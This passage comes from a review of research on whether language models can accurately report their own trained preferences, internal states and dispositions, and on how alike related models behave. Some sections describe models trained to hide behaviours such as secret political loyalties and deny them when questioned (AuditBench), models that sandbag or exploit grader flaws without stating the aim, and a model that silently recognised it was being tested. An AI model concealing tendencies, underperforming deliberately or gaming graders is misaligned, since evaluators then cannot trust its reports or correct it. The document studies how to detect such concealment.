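This delay is evidence against the simplest form of the stored-fact explanation. If training on choices automatically stored a description of them, accurate reports should have appeared along with accurate choices. It also means that a model can act reliably on a preference it misdescribes. The delay may be specific to Qwen. In Google's Gemma 4, only the 31-billion-parameter version produced accurate reports, and these developed either together with the choices or not at all, depending on the training settings.

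Atkinson and colleagues then looked for where the preferences were stored. When they removed the adapter's effect layer by layer, the later version of Qwen3-32B, which reported accurately, depended on layers five or six places closer to the input than the earlier version did. They guess that a model can report a preference only if the preference is stored before the layers that put things into words. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in Qwen3-14B, which had failed to report its preferences. Its reports became much more accurate. When they trained only later layers, its reports were useless or worse.

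For the main test, the researchers made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair had learned the same character's preferences from the same data and chose equally well, but only one reported those preferences accurately. They estimated how much each part of the newly trained adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, then calculated how similar the two patterns were. The similarity averaged .34 in the accurate reporters and .08 in the others. In the accurate reporters, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, reporting still relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49.

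These attribution scores are approximations, so the researchers also switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measured how much performance on the other task this restored. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover the same amount.

So in the models that report accurately, the choice and the report seem to depend on some of the same learned material. This weakens the stored-fact objection without quite removing it, because the shared material could be a fact, such as "Macbeth dislikes large flats", which the model looks up both to choose and to report. But then the fact would help drive the behaviour, and a report that used it would change if the behaviour did. The objection is serious only when the description is stored separately from what drives the behaviour.

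The method can't yet establish whether an individual model's self-reports are accurate. The two groups overlap, and Atkinson and colleagues say that low similarity is not strong evidence of a false report. Within a single model, the correlation between similarity and the accuracy of its reports about different characters was only .20. These results also concern only simple preferences over five attributes, which the model adopts when told to imagine being a character such as Macbeth.

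### Tendencies that arise in ordinary training

A tendency that researchers deliberately train into a model is unusually easy for it to report. The researchers train the model repeatedly on one behaviour, which leaves a strong and simple trace in its activations, and they usually ask about that exact behaviour. Sycophancy, by contrast, develops over several stages of training alongside thousands of other habits, and an evaluator may not know to ask about it.

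Models describe their trained behaviours much less often when the questions are open. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to have hundreds of odd behaviours, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or downplaying fire risks. They then asked the models general questions, for example whether they had any unusual characteristics. Three Qwen models of very different sizes described the installed behaviour less than 10% of the time, and the larger ones did no better than the smallest. The high scores for risk and insecure code therefore depend partly on asking a question that names the subject.

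Shenoy and colleagues raised the rate by training one further adapter across many of these fine-tuned models to make each state its own behaviour. When they attached it to Qwen3-14B models with new behaviours from the same broad categories, the models described those behaviours correctly 77% of the time. Very small adapters also helped, so the researchers think the models already contained the information and the adapter only helped them report it.

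They also tested whether the adapter could reveal a behaviour that the original model already had, which is closer to what a developer with a finished model would face. When they installed a behaviour after training the adapter, the model reported it in 22% to 26% of answers. When the behaviour was there from the start, the rate fell to 8% to 10%. Without the adapter, the rate was zero. The adapter also made ordinary models claim behaviours they didn't have, usually ones from its own training set. An evaluator using this method would get more false leads from the models that matter most, those whose tendencies nobody installed.

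This fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models' reports about their existing tendencies mostly describe AI assistants in general. The two lines of research are compatible because a model can have some access to a strong, recent change in its behaviour but very little to the many weaker tendencies that make up its ordinary character. The results on installed tendencies may therefore be most useful for checking whether fine-tuning had an unintended effect.

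### Tendencies that include concealment

Some tendencies directly affect what a model reports about itself. For example, a model trained to secretly promote a country's interests would have to deny doing so to keep the secret.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 worrying behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties. The training used either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour. At first, the models often disclosed their behaviour when asked directly. The researchers then trained them to answer the questions that had led to disclosures without revealing anything. After that, the models rarely disclosed their behaviour, even in response to new questions, but they still had it.

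After the training against confession, models that had learned from documents confessed more readily than those that had learned from examples, as one would expect if some confessions were recalled from a written description. This result also counts against relying on self-reports, because a tendency that develops through feedback on a model's own behaviour would normally come without such a description.

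Training can also make models more willing to confess. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to make factual errors and then admit them when questioned. The models became more likely to confess a hidden objective in sabotage tasks, even under instructions to conceal it. However, a model that conceals something because it was instructed to may be easier to persuade to confess than one that training has made secretive.

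Shenoy and colleagues' adapter changes the model that answers, so it doesn't rely on the original model's willingness to disclose its tendencies. An automated investigator using the adapter identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of its attempts on the AuditBench models, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The adapter was less precise on two models that an earlier research team had trained to underperform deliberately. With it, these models claimed some form of deliberate underperformance in 33% of their answers, compared with 16% for models without that tendency. One such claim is therefore about twice as likely from a model with the tendency, and would raise the estimated probability that a model has it from 10% to roughly 19%.

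With the adapter, a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in an automated grader also reported 16 of its 52 habits, compared with two without it. Even with the adapter, the model never mentioned the aim that connected these habits, which was to get a high score from the grader. An evaluator who relied only on its reports would therefore not have been warned of what it would do when a new flaw appeared.

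## Whether models can report their internal states

Besides describing lasting habits learned in fine-tuning, models make claims about what is happening inside them at a given moment, such as "I am unsure about this answer". Researchers can check such a claim only if they know the internal state by some other means. In late 2025, Lindsey used concept injection to create a known internal state. He added the activation pattern of a known concept to a running model, then asked the model whether it noticed anything.

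### How concept injection works

The main experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* has four steps.

1. Lindsey gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at one layer, just before it starts to reply. He does the same for many other words and subtracts their average. The pattern that remains, **v**, represents bread in particular.
2. In a new conversation, he explains that he can inject thoughts into the model's network and will do so in some trials. He then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
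3. In injection trials, he changes the layer's activations from **h** to **h** + α**v**, where α is the strength of the injection. He starts just before the question and continues until the reply ends. In control trials, he changes nothing.
4. Another model scores the reply. A successful reply makes sense, claims a detection, names the concept, and claims the detection *before* it mentions the concept.

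The last condition excludes cases where the model infers the injection from its own output. Injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to talk about bread, and it could then notice the word in what it wrote and conclude that something was wrong. In one failed trial, the model said it detected nothing, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters.

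Lindsey tested nine Claude models, all of which now have successors. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the best setting, which was a moderately strong injection about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 control trials, the released models never claimed to detect anything. They usually missed weak injections, and after strong ones their replies were about the injected concept itself. For example, after a strong injection of "dust", one model described seeing a speck of dust. Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" worked best.

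So if one of these models names an injected thought, it is probably right. A denial is only weak evidence that nothing was injected, because the models failed to report about 80% of injections correctly.

The rest of what the models say deserves less trust. Opus 4.1 described one thought as a gentle intrusion and another as "artificially placed", but the experiment can't show whether such details are accurate. The model also needed to know what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies seemed to refer to that concept. An evaluator studying an unknown state usually can't tell the model what to look for.

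### Prefilled answers and deliberate control

Lindsey also looked for cases where models use information about their own states without being asked to introspect. He showed a model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and prefilled the reply, meaning he wrote the start of it himself, with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident.

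The model was more likely to accept the prefilled word "bread" as its own answer if Lindsey had injected the concept of bread while it read the sentence. It would even make up a reason for having thought of bread. Injecting another concept, or injecting "bread" only after the prefilled answer, did not have the same effect. The visible text was the same each time, so the model was apparently comparing the word with something it had computed earlier. This is good evidence that models can use their past internal states. It also means a model can claim a choice it never made and then explain it, much as the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's research explained their choice of stockings.

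In another experiment, Lindsey told models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Their activations matched the pattern for aquariums more closely than when he told them *not* to think about aquariums, although most models still showed some of the pattern in that case. Offering a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as telling them to think about it. In Opus 4.1, the pattern faded by the final layer, so it had almost no effect on what the model wrote.

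Lindsey points out that this kind of control may not require introspection. A model could strengthen a pattern without being able to report it. But the result suggests that a model can process a concept that never appears in its output.

### Signals that do not reach the answer

A model that reports a fifth of injections might fail to detect the rest, or it might detect some of them and say "no" anyway. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B detects some injections that it denies. The researchers injected a concept while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then stopped before asking about it. They had fixed the model's first reply in advance, so it contained no clue. To answer correctly, the model had to use what its network had stored from the earlier text.

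When researchers asked a model whether they had injected a concept, the probability of a "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one. They then added a document explaining how a model could access its earlier processing, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of a "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

The researchers also translated each layer's activations into probabilities for the model's answer. In injection trials, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers, so something late in the network was suppressing a correct answer.

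Other results suggest that the model did not need an accurate explanation of its own workings. With the same document, accuracy was 84% when the question wrongly described the intervention as fine-tuning, compared with 70% when the description was correct. These figures average the accuracy on injection and control trials, so guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was also 84% with a vague question about whether any concept seemed unusually prominent and a page of meaningless filler text in place of the document. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanation reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%. The wording clearly affects accuracy, but an evaluator couldn't know which wording suits a new model without running injection trials on it.

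Post-training may be partly responsible for the suppression. It teaches models to refuse harmful requests and often to deny that they have thoughts or feelings. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also suppresses correct reports. A model's refusals depend heavily on one direction in its activations, which researchers can remove. The table shows the results of removing it from Gemma 3 27B.

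| Result | Ordinary model | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reports an injection when there is one | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Reports it and names the concept | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| Reports an injection when there is none | 0% | 7.3% |

The increase in false alarms is a real drawback, but it is modest compared with the gain in detection. Suppose there is a 10% chance that researchers have injected a concept. A report of no detection lowers that probability to about 9% if it comes from the ordinary model and to about 4% if it comes from the altered model. A reported detection from the altered model raises it to about 49%. One from the ordinary model would make an injection almost certain, but that model rarely reports detections.

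Macar and colleagues also trained a single small addition to the model's activations. It raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts left out of training, without meaningfully increasing false alarms. The unmodified model's low score therefore understates the information available inside it.

Post-training seems to teach a model to distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one, as well as giving it a strong habit of saying "no". Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues followed another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, through each stage of its training. It learned the distinction only when its developers trained it to prefer one reply in a pair to the other, not when they trained it on examples of good replies.

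Removing the refusal direction can also change answers that nobody can check. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Keeling, 2026) reports that safety training makes models less likely to attribute minds to themselves, to animals and to natural objects, and that removing the refusal direction reverses all three changes. A model that becomes more likely to say it has a mind may therefore be more likely to attribute minds in general. Researchers can count false alarms in concept injection experiments, but they have no comparable test for claims of consciousness.

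Claims about feelings are slightly easier to test. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected pain states into models, told them that somebody might have altered their activations, and gave them a list of possible changes to choose from. The models did not report the pain states. But models also miss most injections of ordinary words, so this is weak evidence about what they would say if a pain state arose naturally.

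### Detecting a change without identifying it

Models often report that something has changed but name the wrong concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models and excluded replies that made no sense.

| Result | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
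| Correct naming at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

When the models guessed wrong, they named common, concrete and pleasant things regardless of which concept the researchers had injected. If they had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should at least be related to it, such as "ship" after an injection of "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect a disturbance but not its content. When a model does name the right concept, the injection has probably just made that word more likely, as it would in any reply.

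Two further experiments support this. In one, the researchers wrote the concept into the conversation as an earlier reply by the model. This helped both models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection. In the other, they stopped injecting just before Qwen began its reply. Naming became much less accurate, but detection did not. Macar and colleagues also found that detection and naming depend on largely separate parts of the network.

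*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports a similar gap in models that process images as well as text. Qwen3-VL-8B detected 61% of concept injections but named only 3.3% of the concepts. It mentioned the right concept more often, 8.7% of the time, when the researchers injected it without asking about injected thoughts. Asking about thoughts improved naming in Gemma-3-27B, so the gap may not be universal.

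Pearson-Vogel and colleagues argue that models do have some access to the content. They gave their Qwen model a numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected earlier. With the best prompt, the model gave "programming" a probability of 99.9% when that was the injected concept, and "death" 89% when that was, but it never identified "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that this test can't distinguish recognition from the ordinary effect of injection, which makes the concept more likely to come up. Stopping the injection before asking the question weakens their objection but doesn't remove it, because the earlier activations still influence the answer.

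Lederman and Mahowald compare these wrong guesses with the mistaken explanations that Nisbett and Wilson collected from people. If the comparison holds, an evaluator should take a model's report that something unusual happened more seriously than its account of what happened.

### Whether injection merely disturbs the answer

A simpler explanation is that injection makes the model less certain about everything. A model normally answers "no" when asked about injected thoughts, so any disturbance could turn some of those answers into "yes". *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) argues that yes-or-no tests of injection have this flaw.

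Lindsey had already checked whether injection makes a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. He injected the same patterns into Opus 4.1 while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was "no", and the model did not say "yes" more often. *Introspection or entropy?*, an online post covering 14 open models from five families, argues that this check is too easy to pass. It reports that injection makes "yes" more likely even for questions such as "Is the Earth flat?", but that the change is easy to miss.

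For example, if an injection multiplies the odds of a "yes" by 20, a 20% probability rises to 83%. A probability of 1 in 100,000 rises only to about 1 in 5,000, and a researcher who counts replies would see no effect. The same disturbance can therefore look like introspection when the answer is uncertain, yet have no visible effect when the answer is obvious.

Several results suggest this can't be the whole explanation. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured probabilities directly and included some questions that were difficult for their model. Injection raised the probability of "yes" by up to 26 percentage points on questions such as "Do snakes have eyelids?" The largest increase on questions about injection was 39 points, but the difficult questions shifted more under several of the prompts. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

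Lederman and Mahowald compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" inside the network. When the question was about injected thoughts, injection made "yes" more likely relative to "no", often by a factor of 10 to 1,000 in the middle layers. This happened even in trials where the model went on to deny detecting one. On unrelated questions, injection made "yes" less likely, which is hard to explain by a general shift towards "yes".

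The models Lederman and Mahowald tested did less well on false questions that resembled the real one. At many layers, the models were as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that they had. Even at one of the better layers, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported injections into itself more often than either of these, so Lederman and Mahowald think a real effect remains. But much of the raw detection rate may come from models agreeing with strange suggestions.

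Macar and colleagues tested whether some concepts simply push the model in a "yes" direction. They took pairs of concepts that the model detected easily, injected the difference between them, then injected the reverse. Both injections produced detections for 23% of the pairs. A single "yes" direction can't explain this, because a pattern and its exact opposite can't both push the model toward "yes".

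Researchers can also avoid yes-or-no questions. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its activations on one of them, and asked it which one. The model was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. It did this without any post-training, whereas the pretrained models in Macar and colleagues' study couldn't tell whether their activations had been altered. The tasks are different enough that both results may be right.

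This is strong evidence that the model can report something about its internal state, but the task may be very easy. A simple classifier that read the model's activations found the altered sentence 99.1% of the time. Even when the network was untrained, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time, because a strong injection leaves a trace that spreads through the network. A model could learn to read this trace without gaining any broader view of its own processing. The model's accuracy also fell sharply, to 37.7%, when Rubin and colleagues altered a slightly later layer.

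### Unusual text and altered activations

Singh and colleagues criticise two kinds of experiment for different reasons. In the first kind, researchers record a model's activations, without using injection, as it reads sentences. They sort the sentences into two groups according to those activations, show the model examples from each group, and ask it to classify new sentences. Success might suggest that the model can inspect its activations.

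Singh and colleagues trained classifiers that were given only the words' initial representations, before the network had processed them in context. The classifiers did as well as the models. In a related test, the researchers chose the groups so that the meaning of the sentences no longer revealed the answer, and the models' accuracy fell to nearly that of always choosing the larger group. These experiments therefore don't establish privileged access. As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, the result doesn't carry over to concept injection, where the text is identical with and without an injection, so a classifier given only the text couldn't detect the injection.

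They also question whether models that report an injected thought are detecting the change to their activations specifically. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Lindsey's basic result had replicated in both Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, but both models often reported an injected thought in these trials too. The researchers then asked the models to identify whether there had been an injection, a manipulation of the text or no intervention. Llama did little better than chance and usually chose injection, while Qwen usually chose no intervention. Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish injection from text manipulation.

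The models may therefore be detecting anything unusual. Singh and colleagues conclude only that success in Lindsey's test isn't enough to show that models can introspect. Even so, a prompt that describes the model as obsessed with bread does change its activations, so a model that reports an unusual thought about bread could be right about its state but wrong about the cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a model could genuinely monitor what a state contains without being able to tell where it came from.

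For an evaluator, this confusion matters less than the high rate of missed injections. Anyone who reads the transcript can see a strange prompt and discount the model's report of an injection, but the model's failure to report most injections is harder to correct for.

In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reproduced a year of these experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. The results were messy. Shiller concludes that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection in open models, and that these factors generally undermine the case for introspection. Replications also conflict. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a failed replication on the same model in which Lederman and Mahowald found an effect.

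Shiller doesn't reach a definite verdict, partly because the models most likely to introspect are closed, and only their developers can alter their activations. He argues that researchers with access to those models now have to show that the models are different. That seems fair, since Lindsey's best results come from two Claude models that outsiders can't test in this way. But Shiller's conclusion also depends on his assumption that we shouldn't expect current training to produce introspection. Someone who does expect it could read the same mixed results more favourably.

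### The dispute over temperature

Concept injection is artificial, so it would be useful to test models on a real property of the system that they might report. Temperature, the randomness setting, looks like a good candidate. The network gives each possible next word a score *z*, and the software then chooses a word with probability proportional to

exp(*z* / *T*)

where *T* is the temperature. At a low temperature, the word with the highest score almost always wins, while at a high one, unlikely words appear more often. The software applies *T* only after the network has finished computing its scores, so the activations at that moment don't contain it. A model has to infer the temperature from the words it has already produced.

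Comșa and Shanahan count such an inference as introspection. Song and colleagues ran their own temperature experiments and found that models can appear to introspect in this lightweight sense but fail the stricter test, which compares them with an outsider who can read the same text.

The blogger Grace Kind adds that the text may not be the model's own. Suppose the temperature is high, but a user has prefilled the reply with an ordinary sentence about elephants. A model that judges from the text will report a low temperature, because its own sampling produced none of the sentence.

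Lindsey's prefilling experiment suggests a better method. A model might compare each word in its reply with its earlier predictions and detect that it keeps producing words it had considered unlikely. This would use information that a reader of the text doesn't have, bringing it closer to what Song and colleagues require. To test this, researchers could give models identical text at different temperatures and see whether their earlier predictions affect the answer. Prefilled text could still cause errors if a model treated someone else's unlikely words as its own.

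### From states to dispositions

A model could notice its current state without knowing its dispositions. For example, a model that could always tell when the concept of giving in was active in its network might warn that it was about to abandon a correct answer, but not know how often it does so. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that models know little about their dispositions, even if they can detect their current states.

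The skills also seem to be separate. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained a small open model to detect injections with 100% accuracy and to name the concept with 84% accuracy. Training on detection alone did little to improve naming, and neither kind of training did much to improve the model's deliberate control of its concepts. A model with a perfect score on injection tests may therefore still be poor at predicting its own behaviour.

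Some tendencies may also depend on processing that the model can't report on. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that models can report, deliberately control and reason flexibly with only a small set of their internal representations. Much more processing happens automatically, outside this set. If a habit such as flattering users depended on that automatic processing, even an honest model with good introspection might fail to mention it. Lindsey suggests testing whether models can detect injected representations of preferences and behavioural tendencies, which would be closer to what evaluators need than tests with words like "bread".

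Information about a model's current state can still help predict its behaviour when the two are closely linked, as when a model behaves better because it recognises a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's activations into text. Anthropic used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was in a test but did not say so. Evaluators could not have learned this from the model's words alone, and knowing it would lead them to put less weight on the model's good behaviour in those cases.

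A developer might train a model to deny having inner states because confident claims of consciousness could mislead users. The model may then give the same denial when an evaluator asks whether a scenario seemed artificial, even if earlier layers of its network contain the correct answer. Repeating the question won't help if the model has learned to deny inner states in general. Perez and Long's proposal to leave self-reports out of training might prevent this, but it wouldn't correct a model that has already been trained to give these denials.

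Evaluators of such a model could use concept injection as a calibration test. They would inject known states, try several wordings of the question, and count the missed injections and false alarms for each. They could then use the best wording to ask about a state that nobody had injected, and know roughly how reliable a "no" was. But the error rates might not apply to such states, because injected states are unlike anything a model encounters in training or ordinary use.

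## How alike related models are

When a model's self-reports are unreliable, an evaluator can look at how related models behave. This helps only if related models behave alike, and several research groups have tried to measure whether they do. They mostly work from outputs alone, because many leading companies keep their models' weights secret. They usually give many models the same prompts, calculate a distance between each pair from their replies, and check whether the closest pairs belong to the same family, such as Claude or Qwen. The distance reflects only the part of the replies that the researchers compare, so two models could phrase everything alike and still differ in how often they lie.

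### Wording

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a formula that geneticists use to compare populations by how common each variant of a gene is. They replaced the populations with models, the genes with prompts, and the variants with the text that comes next. The similarity *S* and distance *D* between two models are

*S* = Σ *P*₁(*a*|*g*) *P*₂(*a*|*g*) / √(Σ *P*₁(*a*|*g*)² × Σ *P*₂(*a*|*g*)²)

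*D* = −log *S*

where *P*₁(*a*|*g*) is how often the first model continues prompt *g* with text *a*, and the sums run over all prompts and continuations. Suppose there is only one prompt, and the first model continues it with "the" 80% of the time and "a" 20% of the time. If a second model splits 60% to 40%, *S* is .94 and *D* is only .06. If the second model always writes "a", *S* falls to .24 and *D* rises to 1.42.

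The prompts were lines from mathematics and coding tests, cut off after 20 to 100 characters. The method compared only the first four characters of each continuation, and about 128 prompts with 32 continuations each were enough to estimate the distances between models well. Yax and colleagues used these distances to draw family trees covering 111 open and 45 closed models. For five Mistral models with a publicly known ancestry, the tree was exactly right. Models from different organisations sometimes ended up close together. OPT and Pythia did, probably because both were trained on versions of the same collection of web pages. The method works less well on chat services, which add hidden text to each prompt.

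The distances also predicted benchmark scores. Yax and colleagues fitted a statistical model to every family but one, then predicted the scores of the remaining family. The predictions' correlation with the real scores averaged .68, so they captured roughly half of the variation. This method takes little computation and gives a rough estimate of how capable an untested model is. But the benchmarks mostly measured knowledge and reasoning, and we can learn little about how a model treats people from four characters of a mathematics solution.

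In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) compared the labels and documentation, such as licences and supported languages, of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. The study didn't measure behaviour, so it doesn't show whether a sibling is a better guide to a model's conduct than a parent.

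### The content of replies

Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, compared 32 models from six families by their whole replies to 10,000 questions. They used another model to convert each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then averaged the distances between two models' replies to the same questions. For 21 of the 32 models, the closest other model was from the same family. Choosing the other model at random would give about 5.

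Newer models also tended to be closer to models from other families (a correlation of −.52 between release date and distance). If this trend continues, a model's relatives will have less of an advantage over other recent models as a guide to its behaviour. Under a second measure, which compares how each model's replies relate to one another, only 14 models had a relative as their nearest neighbour, and Gemini 3.1 Pro paired with Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. Models in the same family weren't always close either, since Qwen2.5-72B was further from the other models than any except the very old GPT-2.

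All the questions came from public benchmarks, and many have one right answer. Two models that know the answer will give similar replies, so the shrinking distances may partly reflect better knowledge. Wording also affects the measure, and Qiao and colleagues recorded only one reply to each question. Their map therefore shows what models write in answer to test questions and gives little information about their dispositions.

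They also prove a result that helps explain why models that are alike on one set of prompts may not share a disposition. For any prompt, the total variation distance between two models is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of replies. If this distance averages .01 over a set of prompts, the rate of any behaviour on that set can differ by at most one percentage point. But if the user pushes back in only 1% of the prompts, one model could give way every time in those cases and the other never, and the average could still be .01.

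### Answer choices

One-word answers remove most differences in phrasing. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees named, so two models that both answer "oak" aren't necessarily related. To find similarities within model families, Parikh counted how often two models gave the same *uncommon* answer, giving rarer answers more weight.

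The nearest neighbour was a relative for 56 of the 93 models that had relatives in the study, compared with about 43 that Parikh would have expected by chance. This baseline shuffles the particular words but preserves each model's tendency to give the most common answer, a runner-up or something rarer. It is high because relatives often share these tendencies, which would make many of them nearest neighbours even if no family were more likely to use particular words. The excess of about 13 models shows that families do differ in the words they use. None of the 5,460 possible pairs stood out once Parikh had allowed for these tendencies, but the test had little power to detect a link between two particular models, so it can't rule out such links.

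Parikh also scored how unusual each model's answers were, in bits. Each additional bit means that the other models are, on average, half as likely to give those answers. Claude Fable 5 scored 1.76 and its sibling Claude Sonnet 5 scored 1.19. For example, Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese all eight times, whereas most models preferred cheddar. The order reversed in later releases, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 1.30, so the earlier pair was a poor guide to which of the later two would be more conventional.

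Models built on the same base model can still give different answers. DeepSeek built V3-0324 and V3.2 on the same pretrained model, but they scored 1.61 and 3.23, and their most common answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. Some of this gap arose because V3.2's word choice was more random. At the lowest temperature setting, the scores were 1.48 and 2.03, and the remaining difference must come from training after the base model.

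To learn more about when these habits form, Parikh tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. The pretrained version scored 5.88. Training on examples of good replies lowered the score to 2.44, and the later stages lowered it only to 2.15. Part of the first drop came from the model learning to answer questions at all. When Parikh looked at probabilities instead of written answers, the pretrained version already favoured the most common answer in 68% of categories. So pretraining seems to supply many of the preferences, and post-training determines how consistently the model expresses them.

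Some developers' methods narrow a model's answers more than others. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that a measure of uniformity across repeated answers was 1.0% for the pretrained Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for its post-trained version, but only 1.0% for a post-trained Mistral model. Settings can also change a model's score without changing its weights. In the census, turning off step-by-step reasoning raised the average score of the 25 models with that option from 1.54 to 2.10, a difference about as large as the gap between Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.

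A preference for gouda is a stable tendency, but few evaluators need to know about it. Parikh acknowledges that the census doesn't cover tone, style or behaviour over a conversation.

### Tool use and distillation

Tool use is closer to what evaluators care about, because it involves actions. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Any model that cancels a flight must call the cancellation tool, so agreement on that step isn't evidence of shared habits. The researchers therefore treated a tool as mandatory for a task if every model that succeeded at the task used it, and measured how often two models agreed on whether to use the optional tools. They also compared the order in which models took steps, such as checking a change after making it, and how models reused earlier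 results. A separate model rated the manner of the replies from 1 to 5.

The table shows the similarity of four models to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning on.

| Model | Optional tools | Order of steps | Reuse of results | Average | Manner of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | 79.1% | 79.9% | 94.0% | 84.3% | 3.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81.0% | 74.4% | 93.7% | 83.0% | 3.85 |
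| Kimi-K2, reasoning on | 82.6% | 70.8% | 94.7% | 82.7% | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 69.4% | 87.7% | 76.1% | 2.70 |

Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, resembled Sonnet 4.5 more closely than Opus 4.1 did in two of the three kinds of tool habit. It agreed with Sonnet about optional tools more often than Sonnet did with its own reasoning turned off. On average, though, the two Claude comparisons showed slightly more similarity. In a separate comparison, pairs of models from the same family scored 5.9 percentage points higher than a pair from different families, but there were only three pairs.

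Distillation is one possible explanation for Kimi-K2's resemblance to Claude. Yang and colleagues tested how distillation affects tool habits by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on 200 records of Sonnet 4.5 at work. The model's similarity to Sonnet rose from .59 to .72, while its similarity to DeepSeek-R1, which wasn't used in the training, fell from .64 to .59. A model can therefore acquire habits from another company's model through text alone. This doesn't prove that Moonshot trained Kimi-K2 on Claude's outputs, since similar training data or methods could also produce similar habits.

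The resemblance also varied with whether the models completed the task, so an evaluator could not infer how alike they were in failure from their successes. When both models completed a task, Kimi-K2 and Claude agreed on optional tools far more than GPT-5 and Claude did (.66 against .20). When both failed, Kimi-K2 agreed slightly more with GPT-5 than with Claude (.39 against .36).

Kimi-K2 and Claude also sound alike, and both often use exclamations such as "Perfect!" Among the models from other companies, similarity to Claude in manner correlated with similarity in tool use at only .49. A shared cheerful style is therefore only weak evidence that two chatbots will act alike. The actions compared were also limited to routine customer service and did not include lying or sabotage.

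### Opinions under different conditions

Varying the conditions and checking whether related models respond in the same way tests dispositions more directly. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) did this with four political science experiments. Motivated reasoning means judging information by whether it supports a conclusion one already wants. In one experiment, some participants expected to have to justify their party affiliation and others their opinion, which changed how they judged an energy law. The researchers gave the same material to ten models, two from each of five families.

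Only the two Mistral models behaved consistently alike. The similarity between OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and o3-mini varied across the four experiments, where the rank correlations between their responses to the various conditions were .75, .28, −.15 and .52. In the third experiment, GPT-4o mini was much closer to Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, with a correlation of .57.

This evidence against family resemblance is weaker than "one family in five" suggests. Many models declined to answer so often that Pate and colleagues had to leave them out. The Mistral result comes from only two of the four experiments, and the two Claude models never both gave enough answers in the same experiment to be compared. The two Qwen models correlated moderately, at .57 and .59, in the two experiments where they could be compared. Each family's pair also combined a model that reasons step by step with one that doesn't,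 so the paired models were not very closely related.

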